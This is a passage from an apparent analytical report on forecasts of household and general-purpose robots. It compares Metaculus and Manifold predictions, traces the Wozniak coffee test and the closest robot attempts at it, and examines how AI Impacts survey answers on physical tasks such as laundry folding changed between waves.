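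If the probability is spread evenly between April 2029 and August 2032, the Metaculus forecasters gave success before 2030 about a 30 percent chance, while Manifold's traders gave it 49 to 53 percent at about the same time. The two questions share a title but may have different terms, which could explain part of the gap. Manifold may also attract more enthusiasts. The sceptical trader of late 2022 said they were a pessimist on that site and an optimist almost everywhere else.

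Several other Metaculus questions have forecasts from two or more dates.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine builds with LEGO as well as a kindergartner | September 2026 (as of December 2024) | March 2027 (autumn 2025) | 214, then 219 |
| Robot on sale that changes nappies | June 2040 (December 2024) | July 2041 (autumn 2025) | 17, then 18 |
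| Humanoid that the public can't tell from a human | February 2050 (December 2024) | August 2056 (September 2025) | 63, then 66 |
| First general AI system | April 2030 (February 2025) | April 2033 (February 2026) | 1,499, then about 1,800 |
| The same | April 2033 (February 2026) | November 2030 (October 2026) | About 1,800, then 1,900 |
| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video, before 2030 | 45% (autumn 2025) | 74% (July 2026) | 72, then 112 |
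| Robot on sale that builds a personal computer | August 2030 (about June 2026) | February 2030 (October 2026) | 19, then 23 |

All the medians in the first four rows moved later. In most of them the change in opinion was smaller than it looks.

The LEGO question is the best example of outdated forecasts. At the end of December 2024, Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* had a median of 18 September 2026, but its 25th-percentile date was 15 June 2024, more than six months in the past. Because the question was still open, an attentive forecaster would have given those past months almost no probability. Many of the 214 forecasters had evidently not updated their answers for a long time.

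Removing the probability on dates that had already passed and scaling up the rest corrects for this. If the probability is spread evenly between the published dates, the corrected median is near the end of 2028. In autumn 2025 the 25 percent date, 28 April 2025, had again passed, and the same correction gives about the same median. This removes the six-month delay in the published median, and nothing suggests that forecasters became more pessimistic about LEGO during 2025. They may not have been following the question.

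Metaculus's median forecast for the nappy question was June 2040 in December 2024, and over about the next ten months it moved 13 months later. The ten months without success explain most of the shift, and one new participant among 18 could account for the rest. The task demands high reliability, because hardly any parent would accept a 5 percent failure rate. These forecasters expected to wait about nine years longer for it than the others did for a general household robot.

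The forecast shifted much more on Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created* (2023), which concerns a humanoid that the general public cannot distinguish from a person. The median moved from February 2050 in December 2024 to August 2056 by September 2025. But forecasters had spread their probability thinly. In December 2024, the 25 percentage points between the median and the 75 percent date covered more than 23 years, or about one point a year, so a change of only about 7 points was enough to move the median by six and a half years.

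Metaculus forecasters also expected sales to come before reliability. In October 2025, the 23 participants in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) gave a median forecast of 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Another 161 forecasters expected Tesla's humanoid to first go on sale to American consumers in May 2029, according to a list beside Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024). Combined with the August 2032 median for a reliable, general humanoid, these forecasts imply that millions of households will have a humanoid well before a reliable, general one exists. The forecasts came from three different groups, but they are consistent if remote operators handle what the robots can't.

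### The general-AI question and its model car

The trader who blamed longer AI timelines in December 2025 was right that timelines were lengthening. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a stored copy from a year later, shows a median of April 2033. Assuming the chance is the same every year, the earlier median implies about 12.7 percent a year and the later one about 9.3 percent, a fall of just over a quarter. The household market's rate also fell by about a quarter between January and December 2025. A single match could be a coincidence, but longer AI timelines fit the household market's fall better than any robot release does.

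The general-AI question also has a physical requirement. A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score at least 90 percent on a broad set of knowledge questions and meet a third software-based standard. Given suitable motors and written instructions, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car or something equivalent, though one successful demonstration is enough.

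The general AI system must meet every condition, including assembling the model car, so the assembly demonstration is at least as likely by any date as the system itself. Anyone who gives 50 percent to general AI by the end of 2030 must therefore give at least 50 percent to the model car by then. This forecast is more informative about dexterity than about housework, because the robot can fail many times before the demonstration that counts, it has only one kind of object to assemble, and the terms don't mention unfamiliar kitchens or unattended work. The median date for general AI is also a poor guide to when a robot will first build the car, because another condition could be the hardest to meet.

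Between February and 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median moved almost two and a half years earlier, to 8 November 2030. The range also narrowed, with a quarter of the probability before March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. The 2025 pessimism about general AI was temporary, and if the household-robot market follows general AI timelines, its price may have recovered during 2026.

### More optimistic robot forecasts in 2026

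Among the robot questions, the clearest rise was in Metaculus' forecast of whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000 will be commercially available before 2030. The probability rose from 42–45 percent in October 2025 to 74 percent by 21 July 2026, even though the deadline was nine months closer. The implied probability per year rose from about 13 percent to about 32 percent.

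The page lists the $\pi_{0.7}$ release of April 2026 as one reason for a higher chance, so there is at least a written link between a VLA and a forecast that rose. It also lists the collapse in humanoid prices through Chinese mass production, NEO's prototype, and the many robots that already cost less than $20,000. Half of this question is a price limit, which cheaper motors can satisfy without a better model. The list's labels should also be read with care, because an entry about actuator reliability and safety certification delaying adoption is labeled "Increases Likelihood".

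Forty of the 112 forecasters had joined since autumn 2025. Because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, these newcomers could have produced much of the increase even if earlier participants hardly changed their forecasts. The question's title also sets no success rate, so a robot that learned a new chore from video but failed at it one time in four might still count. The 29-point rise on Metaculus is consistent with a much smaller change in the chance of a robot that meets Manifold's terms.

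The Metaculus user exmateriae lists newer robot questions and an announcement of an Epoch AI Robotics Series in *Questions by exmateriae*. In mid-October 2026, the median date from 32 forecasters for when robots that build IKEA furniture on their own would be commercially available was November 2029. That implies a probability of slightly over 50 percent before 2030, compared with 40 percent on Manifold's IKEA market eleven months earlier, though the two questions have different terms.

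Over a few months, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* moved from August 2030, with 19 forecasters, to February 2030, with 23. The earlier version of the question already listed $\pi_{0.7}$ and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, both from April 2026, as reasons to expect an earlier date. Those releases had been public for some time before the median moved, so later news or the four new participants are likelier causes.

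A third question is about robots that can build a small house on their own. Its 16 forecasters had a median of August 2032, the same month that 53 other people had given a year earlier for a reliable household robot. Few of them are likely to expect both abilities to arrive at the same time. The household forecast may have moved to an earlier date by October 2026, or the 16 may be more optimistic than the 53. Either explanation is plausible with groups this small.

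## The coffee test and forecasts of when a robot will pass it

To pass the coffee test, a robot has to make just one cup of coffee in a house it has never entered, whereas a reliable household robot would have to do several chores day after day. The test is older than any VLA, and forecasters have given it some of the highest probabilities of any household milestone.

### Wozniak's remark and Goertzel's test

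In an interview published in PC World in July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* (2013).

In October 2009, two years after the remark, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel held a workshop at the University of Tennessee on milestones towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with the broad range of abilities that people have. In the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant describes turning the remark into a "Wozniak Test" and proposing it there. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose owner has no connection with the developers. It knocks or rings, explains itself and goes in when invited. Then it finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and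 serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

The participant chose coffee for an economic reason. Programmers could hand-code most of the necessary skills, but building a coffee maker into the robot would be much cheaper. The only sensible way to pass would therefore be to give the robot general learning skills, which would also work for other chores. This argument assumes that nobody would pay to pass the test for its own sake. Now that the test is well known, a robot company might train a robot on coffee alone for the publicity.

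Goertzel, Arel and ten others published the workshop's results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams et al., 2012). They wanted test environments in which a system could not rely on a fixed library of objects. They also warned that a loosely specified test may produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers struggle to repeat.

In Goertzel's rather loose version of the coffee test, as MIRI quotes it, the robot must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee". That includes identifying the coffee machine, working out what its buttons do and finding the coffee in a cabinet. This version drops the conversation at the door and the serving. MIRI thought it was probably harder than passing a 30-minute Turing test and probably easier than earning a university degree or doing most paid jobs.

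Wozniak later turned the prediction into a challenge. Assembly Magazine reports that he invited inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee.

### What each step requires

Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's* has the most detailed terms. It is one of several play-money markets with the same wording but different deadlines. The robot must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen, identify the tools and ingredients, and make a proper cup of coffee within 20 minutes. Someone must also publish a report on the robot and its performance, and a journal or news outlet must cover the result.

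| Step | Abilities it needs |
|---|---|
| Enter an unfamiliar home | Get through the door, cope with steps and different floors, avoid furniture, people and pets |
| Find the kitchen | Explore without a map, recognise a kitchen from a partial view, remember which rooms it has seen |
| Find tools and ingredients | Guess where people keep coffee, open unfamiliar cupboards and drawers, read labels, keep track of what it has found |
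| Make the coffee | Work out unfamiliar controls, measure coffee, pour water, do everything in the right order, notice and correct mistakes |

Moving from room to room is probably the more mature part. Rivière and Denain found that robots already navigate commercially, for example to deliver food in several cities, but that most household tasks have not reached commercial use. Searching for ingredients is a problem for any VLA without a memory, because it has no record of which cupboards it has opened.

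The Foresight participant thought the hardest part was using all these abilities together. Researchers normally define and set up a task before they test a robot on it. In a stranger's kitchen, the robot has to discover for itself that the filter papers have run out or that someone left the jug in the dishwasher.

### The closest attempts

IEEE Spectrum's *Why Teaching a Robot to Fetch a Cup of Coffee Matters* describes an early project in which a PR2, the type of robot that folded towels at Berkeley, went to a coffee shop and collected a cup of coffee from the staff. The robot didn't make the coffee, but it did get through heavy, spring-loaded doors. US accessibility law fixes the height of door handles in such buildings, so the robot could find the door's surface and move its gripper sideways at that height until it met the handle. It could not rely on a standard handle height in a private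 house.

In January 2024 Figure released a video of its first humanoid making coffee with a capsule machine. The robot put in the capsule, closed the lid and pressed the button. It stood at the machine with the cup and capsule ready, so it skipped the first three steps and part of the fourth.

The best attempt at the search came from the University of Edinburgh. According to its *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), a robot arm took a spoken request, looked for a mug in drawers with opening mechanisms it had never encountered, and mixed instant coffee from a jar with water from a kettle in a set ratio. It carried on if someone bumped or moved the mug. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The robot was a single arm with seven joints, so it did not have to enter a house or find the kitchen. Because the coffee was instant, it also did not have to work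 out how to use a coffee machine.

In *Being-0* (2025), a humanoid took a cup from a table, walked to a coffee machine and put the cup in place. The task combined walking with handling objects, but it took place in a room labelled as the robot laboratory. Physical Intelligence's espresso robots handled more complicated equipment and ran for a whole working day. But they had practised that job, and everything they needed was at their station, so they didn't have to enter a house or search cupboards.

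Nobody appears to have published an attempt at the whole test in an unfamiliar home in 2026. The coffee task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark from October, starts with the cup and beans already at the machine. The robot positions the cup, pours in the beans, puts the bag back, operates the machine and takes the cup away. The task covers the fourth step of the test fairly completely but leaves out the other three.

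No developer appears to have claimed a pass either. The Manifold market was still open and trading at 73 percent in May 2026, which suggests that no robot had passed. The market's description also states that none has, but this is weaker evidence because the sentence is identical in copies from January 2025 and May 2026 and may be out of date.

Most of the steps these projects left out involve coping with an unfamiliar house. Robots have since shown some of the missing abilities in other projects. The $\pi_{0.5}$ robot worked in homes it had never entered, and $\pi_{0.7}$ got partway through using an air fryer without coaching. A robot that did both in one run, and could also find the coffee, would be close to passing the test.

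### Manifold's prices and how badly they fit together

All but the last row in this table concern a robot.

| Market | Date of copy | Price | Traders | Play money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass before 2035 | 9 January 2025 | 92% | 8 | 341 |
| Pass before 2030 | 9 April 2025 | 80% | 14 | 338 |
| Pass before 2029 | 2 November 2025 | 56% | 18 | 1,377 |
| Pass before 2029 | 9 May 2026 | 73% | 22 | About 1,800 |
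| A human passes before 2040 | 13 July 2025 | 76% | 23 | 1,131 |

A later deadline should have a higher price, and it does. The size of the steps is odd, though. If the 56, 80 and 92 percent had all applied at the same time, a robot that had not passed by the end of 2028 would have had a 55 percent chance of passing in 2029 alone:

$$\frac{0.80-0.56}{1-0.56} \approx 0.55$$

The implied yearly rate was about 23 percent before 2029 and about 17 percent from 2030 to 2034. It is hard to see why 2029 should stand out so much. By early November 2025 a trader on Manifold had asked about the big jump between the 2029 and 2030 markets, and no reply appears below the question.

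In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created that is capable of* gave a 38 percent chance of a pass in 2025–2027, 33 percent in 2028–2030 and 12 percent in 2031–2033. The first two add up to a 71 percent chance of a pass before 2031. Three months earlier, the market probability of a pass before 2030 was 80 percent. These figures would be inconsistent if they described the same moment, because every pass before 2030 is also a pass before 2031.

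If both sets of prices were available at once, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit. A share that pays 100 if no robot passes before 2030 would cost 20, and shares in the two earliest periods of the year market would cost 38 and 33. Together the three would cost 91 and pay at least 100 whatever happened. But buying them would have moved the prices, and in markets this small the profit would have been a few units of play money. A June 2025 copy of the Manifold year market shows the same 23 traders and 528 units traded as the July copy, so it seems nobody traded for a month.

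The 80 percent figure seems the least reliable. It came from 14 people and 338 units, and it is higher than the roughly 60 percent that the year market implies for a pass before 2030 if the 33 percent is spread evenly over its three years. The year market also implies about 49 percent for a pass before 2029, not far from the 56 percent that the separate market showed in November.

Only one market shows a change over time, a rise from 56 to 73 percent between November 2025 and May 2026. The higher probability and the shorter time left raise the implied yearly rate from 23 to about 39 percent. In the comments, Manifold traders pointed to a video from the robotics developer MindOn and to SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that acts in virtual 3D worlds. Nobody mentioned $\pi_{0.7}$, which had come out three weeks before the May copy of the page. Another trader had bought YES after a robot launch,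 expecting a pass in 2026, but then complained that the company was still collecting training data in its first customers' homes. The rise agrees with the more optimistic robot forecasts on Metaculus in 2026, but only four traders had joined the market, and they had traded roughly 400 units.

The last row of the table is a joke market. Manifold's *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's* copies the robot market's terms, including the public report on the "design" of the successful human. People can already make coffee in a friend's house, but the market's price for a human passing by the end of 2039 was 76 percent, lower than the 92 percent that Manifold showed in January for a robot passing by the end of 2034. The copy of the human market's page from September 2025 shows the same price, number of traders and volume as in July.

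Some of the missing 24 points may reflect reasonable doubt that any journal or newspaper will report a person making coffee. The robot markets require the same documentation, but a company whose robot passed would be eager to publish. The rest probably comes from traders who were joking or indifferent. The parody market had more traders than any robot market with a fixed deadline, so a count of about 20 traders doesn't guarantee that a price is informative.

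### Gary Marcus's bet and the competent cook

A much larger group backs the other forecast. In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI claims, offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not, but Musk did not take the bet. Marcus listed five tasks and predicted that AI would manage no more than two of them by the end of 2029. One was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which he presented as an extension of Wozniak's test. The others were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

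Matthew Barnett, who apparently also created the Manifold coffee markets, posted Marcus's cook task on Metaculus as *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. In October 2024, the community prediction was 27 percent before 2030, from 296 forecasters. The predictions were 88 percent for the bug-free code, 83 percent for the proofs and 96 percent for more than two of Marcus's items. Forecasters therefore expected Musk's side to be right, even though they thought AI would probably fail the cook task. In 2013, MIRI had ranked a physical task as easier than paid work, but by 2024 forecasters were much more confident that software would be able to do a programmer's work than that a robot would be able to do a cook's.

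In July 2025 the median on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* was 26 percent, from 302 forecasters. The mean was 33.5 percent, which indicates that a minority gave much higher probabilities. The implied yearly rate had risen slightly, from about 5.9 to 6.5 percent, because the median had barely fallen in nine months even though less time remained. At a constant rate it would have fallen to 24 percent. That two-point difference is too small to credit to any model, even though all or nearly all of $\pi_0$, Helix, Gemini Robotics and $\pi_{0.5}$ had appeared since the earlier forecast. Many of the forecasters may never have returned to the question after first answering it.

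A low figure was reasonable given the evidence. In early 2026 Rivière and Denain still gave cooking their lowest grade. One of the household challenges in Scientific American is to fry an egg and put it on a plate, but a competent cook must be able to make dozens of such dishes with unfamiliar pans in unfamiliar kitchens.

### Why one success and dependable work have different odds

Part of the gap between 80 and 26 percent comes from the two sites, since Manifold's traders were also more optimistic than Metaculus forecasters about a general household robot. Most of the rest comes from differences in what the robot has to do. In the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, the coffee test is a small part of a housekeeper's job. The test is also narrower than cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. A competent robot cook could almost certainly make coffee, but a robot that made coffee once might be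 unable to boil an egg.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. The Manifold terms don't limit how often a team may try or oblige it to report its failures. If a robot succeeds in one home with probability $p$ and the team tries $N$ homes, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose the test has eight steps and the robot completes each one 70 percent of the time. It would then make coffee in about 5.8 percent of homes ($0.7^8$). A team that tried it in 50 homes would have a 95 percent chance of filming at least one success, even though a family that owned the same robot would get coffee on only about one morning in 17.

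A much less capable robot might need to try more homes than a team would be willing to visit. The models in RoboColosseum succeeded in 0.4 percent of attempts at the hardest tasks. At that rate, a robot would need to make one attempt in each of 173 homes to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Differences between homes widen the gap further. A robot that can only use a capsule machine with the capsules visible beside it will fail in most houses every time. It can still pass the test in a house that suits it, whereas a robot cook for arbitrary kitchens must also handle the awkward ones. The Manifold terms don't specify who picks the house, but the Foresight version at least requires a householder with no ties to the developers.

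The Manifold terms are also somewhat ambiguous. They require the robot to adjust to variations in equipment, which a strict judge could take to mean more than one kitchen. They use the word "autonomously" only for moving around the home, although a pass by remote control would defeat the purpose of the test. Traders who expect a lenient judge should pay more for YES than those who expect a strict one, even if they agree on how capable robots will be.

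*The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) reports a median expert prediction of 2034 for a stricter version of the test, in which a robot must make coffee in three unfamiliar homes without any mistakes. That date is much closer to what one would expect for dependable work. However, Gunz writes for the investment firm Heptagon Capital and doesn't identify the experts, so the date deserves little weight. Requiring three successes in a row makes the test much harder. A robot needs a success rate of about 79 percent per home to have an even chance of passing, and the robot with a 5.8 percent success rate would pass about once in 5,200 tries.

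LEAP, an expert survey on AI, describes a slow-progress scenario in which household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability of the whole scenario below 0.1 percent. The scenario includes many other abilities, so the writer could give coffee alone a higher probability. It also describes what household robots can generally do, so one filmed success would not be enough to meet it.

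## How AI researchers' survey answers on physical tasks changed

AI researchers have been forecasting when AI will be able to fold laundry since 2016, seven years before RT-2. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time surveying people who had recently published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the 2023 questions were identical to the earlier ones, so the answers should show whether researchers changed their minds about robots.

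### Four physical tasks

Three of the survey's physical tasks date from 2016. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander shortens them to "Fold laundry as well as the best humans", "Physically assemble any Lego set" and "Beat the best humans in a 5K race". A fourth, "Physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", appears in the 2023 results but not on his list of the original 32 tasks. The questionnaire describes all four tasks more fully.

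Forecast dates depend on the definition of success as much as on the task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked respondents to treat a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", and to ignore whether any lab would want to. The dates are therefore closer to forecasts of when a robot could pass the coffee test than of when one will do chores every day.

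The table gives the year by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance of each milestone. The last two rows are for comparison. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every occupation.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2016 | Summer | 11–24 October | December |
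| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Latest major VLA | None | None | RT-2, about three months old | $\pi_0$, about two months old |
| Fold laundry | Mid-2021 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | Not in the summaries |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | Not in the summaries |
| Win a 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | 2033 or earlier | Not in the summaries |
| Wire a new home | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 | Not in the summaries |
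| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The task dates for 2016 and 2022 are medians from Alexander's lists. For 2023, Grace and colleagues name six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Wiring is one of them, at 17 years. The other three physical tasks are not among the six, so respondents expected those by 2033.

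AI Impacts published the newest wave, from 2024, in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork. Its page introducing the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives no date for any physical task, and neither does a Hungarian news account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2024 wave can show how general expectations about AI had moved, but these two sources don't include what respondents expected for physical tasks such as laundry.

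### From 2016 to 2022

Judging by their forecasts, researchers made little progress on laundry or running in these six years. The predicted date moved five and a half years later for laundry and six years later for the 5 km race.

Some slippage was unavoidable, because respondents in the summer of 2022 could no longer give a date of mid-2021 for something that had not happened. It is fairer to measure how far away each task seemed at the time of each survey, and to compare physical tasks with others on the same list. Alexander's list has 14 tasks that involve language, speech or coding, from translation and school essays to writing simple Python programs.

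| Task | Years away in 2016 | Years away in 2022 | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 years later |
| Win a 5 km race | 10 | 10 | 6 years later |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 5 | 1 year later |
| Median of 14 language, speech and coding tasks | 10 | 5 | 2 years later |

The forecast date for the LEGO task came about five years closer, roughly as much as for the typical language or coding task. The dates for laundry and the race hardly came closer. Researchers apparently saw progress in software over those years and much less in robots that handle cloth or run. But with only three physical tasks, a different choice of tasks could easily have given another result.

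Another possible explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but solvable problem, then give the same number six years later. Alexander discusses a similar pattern called Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI tend to be about 30 years away whenever someone makes them. The answer of "five years" for laundry in both surveys fits this habit as well as it fits a considered view that robotics had stalled. Across all 32 tasks, the median date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and forecasting the same number of years ahead.

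Over the same period, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one or two years earlier, depending on how AI Impacts processed the 2022 answers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the first version of that date, 2059, which was 37 years away, compared with 45 years in the 2016 survey.

### After RT-2 and after $\pi_0$

Researchers' general forecasts moved much earlier in the fourteen months between the previous survey and the one in October 2023. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. The robot model RT-2 came out between the surveys, but so did ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues list chatbots and language models, but no robot model, when they describe progress in the year before their survey.

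The individual tasks moved much less. Of the 32 that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2022, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date came forward by one year. This average could hide a large shift in robotics. If the three physical tasks had each moved five years earlier, the other 29 would need to have moved only

$$\frac{32 \times 1.0 - 3 \times 5}{29} \approx 0.6$$

years earlier to produce the same average. Nor does a laundry date of "2033 or earlier" settle the matter, because it is compatible with a move in either direction from 2027. Alexander's medians for 2022 are also a different statistic from the 2023 figures, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading even with an exact 2023 date.

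A shift in forecasts across every kind of question suggests that researchers had become more optimistic about AI in general. If they were also responding to developments in robotics, their forecasts for physical tasks would have shifted more than those for language and coding tasks in the same survey wave. The general shift is clear in 2023, but the published averages neither show nor rule out a separate shift for robotics.

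Between October 2023 and December 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years earlier, less than half the shift in the previous interval, which was also about fourteen months long. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ both appeared in the second interval, so it contained more robotics news than the first. This weakly suggests that VLAs were not driving the general dates, since the second shift would then be expected to be larger. However, robotics may have had a smaller influence that something else masked, and language models also kept improving throughout 2024.

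The latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, predates Helix, Gemini Robotics and $\pi_{0.5}$, so its respondents had not seen a robot tidy a bedroom it had never entered.

### What the gap between tasks and jobs implies

The two general questions might provide indirect evidence about physical work. In 2024, the forecast date for AI doing every occupation was 56 years later than the date for doing every task, although the two sound like nearly the same achievement. Grace and colleagues found a gap of about 70 years in 2023 and suggest several possible reasons. One is that people may picture physical work when they think about occupations but forget it when they think about tasks.

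The respondents' other answers make it doubtful that this was the main reason, so the shrinking gap between 2023 and 2024 may not reflect growing confidence in robots. AI Impacts also asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). Healthcare includes a good deal of physical work, but respondents who thought dexterity was the main obstacle would surely have named more electricians and plumbers.

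The 17-year forecast for wiring a house is better evidence, because the question is explicitly about physical work. Only three of the 39 tasks had later dates, all of them research tasks: writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving famous open problems in mathematics. An electrician in a new house has to climb, drill, pull cable through walls and get everything right for safety reasons. Respondents evidently distinguished this from folding a shirt, which they expected within ten years. AI Impacts first asked about wiring after RT-2, so there is no earlier forecast to compare.

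### Grading the 2016 laundry forecast

Laundry folding was the only physical task in the 2016 survey with a forecast date before 2026. Respondents gave it a 50 percent chance of being achieved by mid-2021. Alexander reviewed the forecasts in 2023 and marked it as not yet achieved.

Whether robots can already fold laundry depends on what counts as success. The Berkeley robot folded 50 towels in a row in 2010, so if towels are enough, the task was complete before AI Impacts asked about it. At least one machine-learning researcher seems to have taken this view in a separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, where the lowest answer for a 90 percent chance of laundry folding was zero years. But matching the best human folder requires speed as well as neat shirts, and robots in early 2026 were still typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, according to Rivière and Denain.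 An ordinary shop assistant would be an easier standard, but a robot that takes several times as long would still fail to meet it.

The feasibility rule can put the graded date up to a year before the first successful demonstration, because a laboratory might have been able to do the task within a year and never tried. Even with that allowance, mid-2021 is too early, since SpeedFolding came a year later and still needed almost two minutes to fold the one shirt it had trained on. By the standard of human quality and speed, the 2016 median was at least four years too early.

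Being late does not make a 50 percent forecast wrong, since half of all such forecasts should miss their date. With a constant yearly chance and a median of 5.5 years, the probability of still waiting after ten years is

$$0.5^{10/5.5} \approx 0.28$$

so the outcome is only mildly surprising. A forecaster who had put the median 20 years away would have given the same outcome a probability of 71 percent. The ratio of the two, about 2.5, is the Bayes factor in favour of the slower forecast. It is a reason to lean towards the pessimist on laundry, but hardly enough to conclude that AI researchers are always too optimistic about robots.

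Judging the respondents' accuracy better requires looking at many forecasts together. By Alexander's count in 2023, the 2016 respondents had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, which looks like good calibration. The successes were all in areas such as language, vision, coding and games, and the only physical task whose forecast date had passed was among the misses. The sample of physical tasks will soon be slightly larger, because the 2016 medians for LEGO and the 5 km race fall in 2026 and the 2022 median for laundry falls in 2027. The race will be the least useful for assessing forecasts about household robots, because a running robot needs balance and strong motors but doesn't have to pick anything up.

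The 2022 respondents did much worse on software, where their predicted dates were too late rather than too early. Nine tasks were achieved sooner than they predicted, and none later. Some of these had been achieved before the survey began. Respondents expected AI to reach the standard of the World Series of Poker in 2027, though Alexander's judges agreed that a program had reached it in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more of the milestones, which respondents had put between four and ten years away. The correlation between the order in which they expected tasks to be achieved and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

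These errors make the 2022 survey's date for laundry a less reliable baseline. If researchers could overlook finished work in their own field, they could also have overlooked progress in robotics, which most of them do not study. An earlier date in the next survey might reflect respondents learning about older results as much as anything a VLA had done.

### How much of a shift could be noise

Very few people took part in more than one wave. Alexander reports that 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022, about 6 percent, had also answered in 2016. In 2023 AI Impacts widened the invitation from two publication venues to six. Where Grace and colleagues checked, respondents from the original two venues gave very similar answers to the full group. The response rate has fallen from 21 percent in 2016 to 17, 15 and finally 10 percent. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the journal version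 of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups had responded at similar rates in 2023, which reduces the concern about nonresponse bias in that wave.

Far fewer people answered about each task than took the survey. In 2023 each person answered about four tasks, giving around 250 estimates per task. If people in the earlier waves also answered about four each, laundry would have had about 44 answers in 2016 and 92 in 2022. Half of those answers would have come from people who gave probabilities for fixed years and never named a date by which the task had a 50 percent chance of being achieved.

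*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 19 researchers gave a median of 10 years to a 50 percent chance of laundry folding, or 2029. That is later than the medians from 2016 and 2022. But a quarter of the 19 answered 3 years or less, and with so few people the median of the whole profession could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3 to 10 years. The differences between the surveys are well within that range, so they aren't good evidence that researchers became more pessimistic and then more optimistic. The same survey gave 9 years for the LEGO task, from 17 people, and 5.5 years for assembling IKEA furniture, from 20.

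The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as a year of research. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for a number of years and the other half for probabilities at fixed dates. In 2023, the first form gave 17 years until high-level machine intelligence and the second gave 34. AI Impacts has used both forms in every wave, so the wording affects the dates more than the changes between waves. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of about 37, so the general shift in 2023 was real and not a product of the wording, though this has not yet been shown for laundry.

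The published dates also depend on a calculation. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, for each person and averaged the curves:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s probability that the task is feasible within $t$ years. The date when the average probability reaches one half can differ a good deal from the median answer. Suppose six out of ten people give laundry folding a 50 percent chance of being feasible within five years and an 83 percent chance within eight, while the other four give it almost no chance within 20 years. The median answer is five years, but the average curve reaches 50 percent only after eight, because $0.6 \times 0.83 \approx 0.5$. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve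 judgement. A change of a year or two in the forecast for a single task is therefore hard to interpret without the individual answers.

The mix of respondents is a further problem for robotics forecasts in particular. The six venues publish machine-learning and general AI research, and none is a robotics conference, so most respondents have probably never worked on robot hardware. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio mentions a bias that could work the other way, since researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues and are probably under-represented in the 2024 wave, though they are not the ideal people to ask about physical tasks such as wiring a house either.

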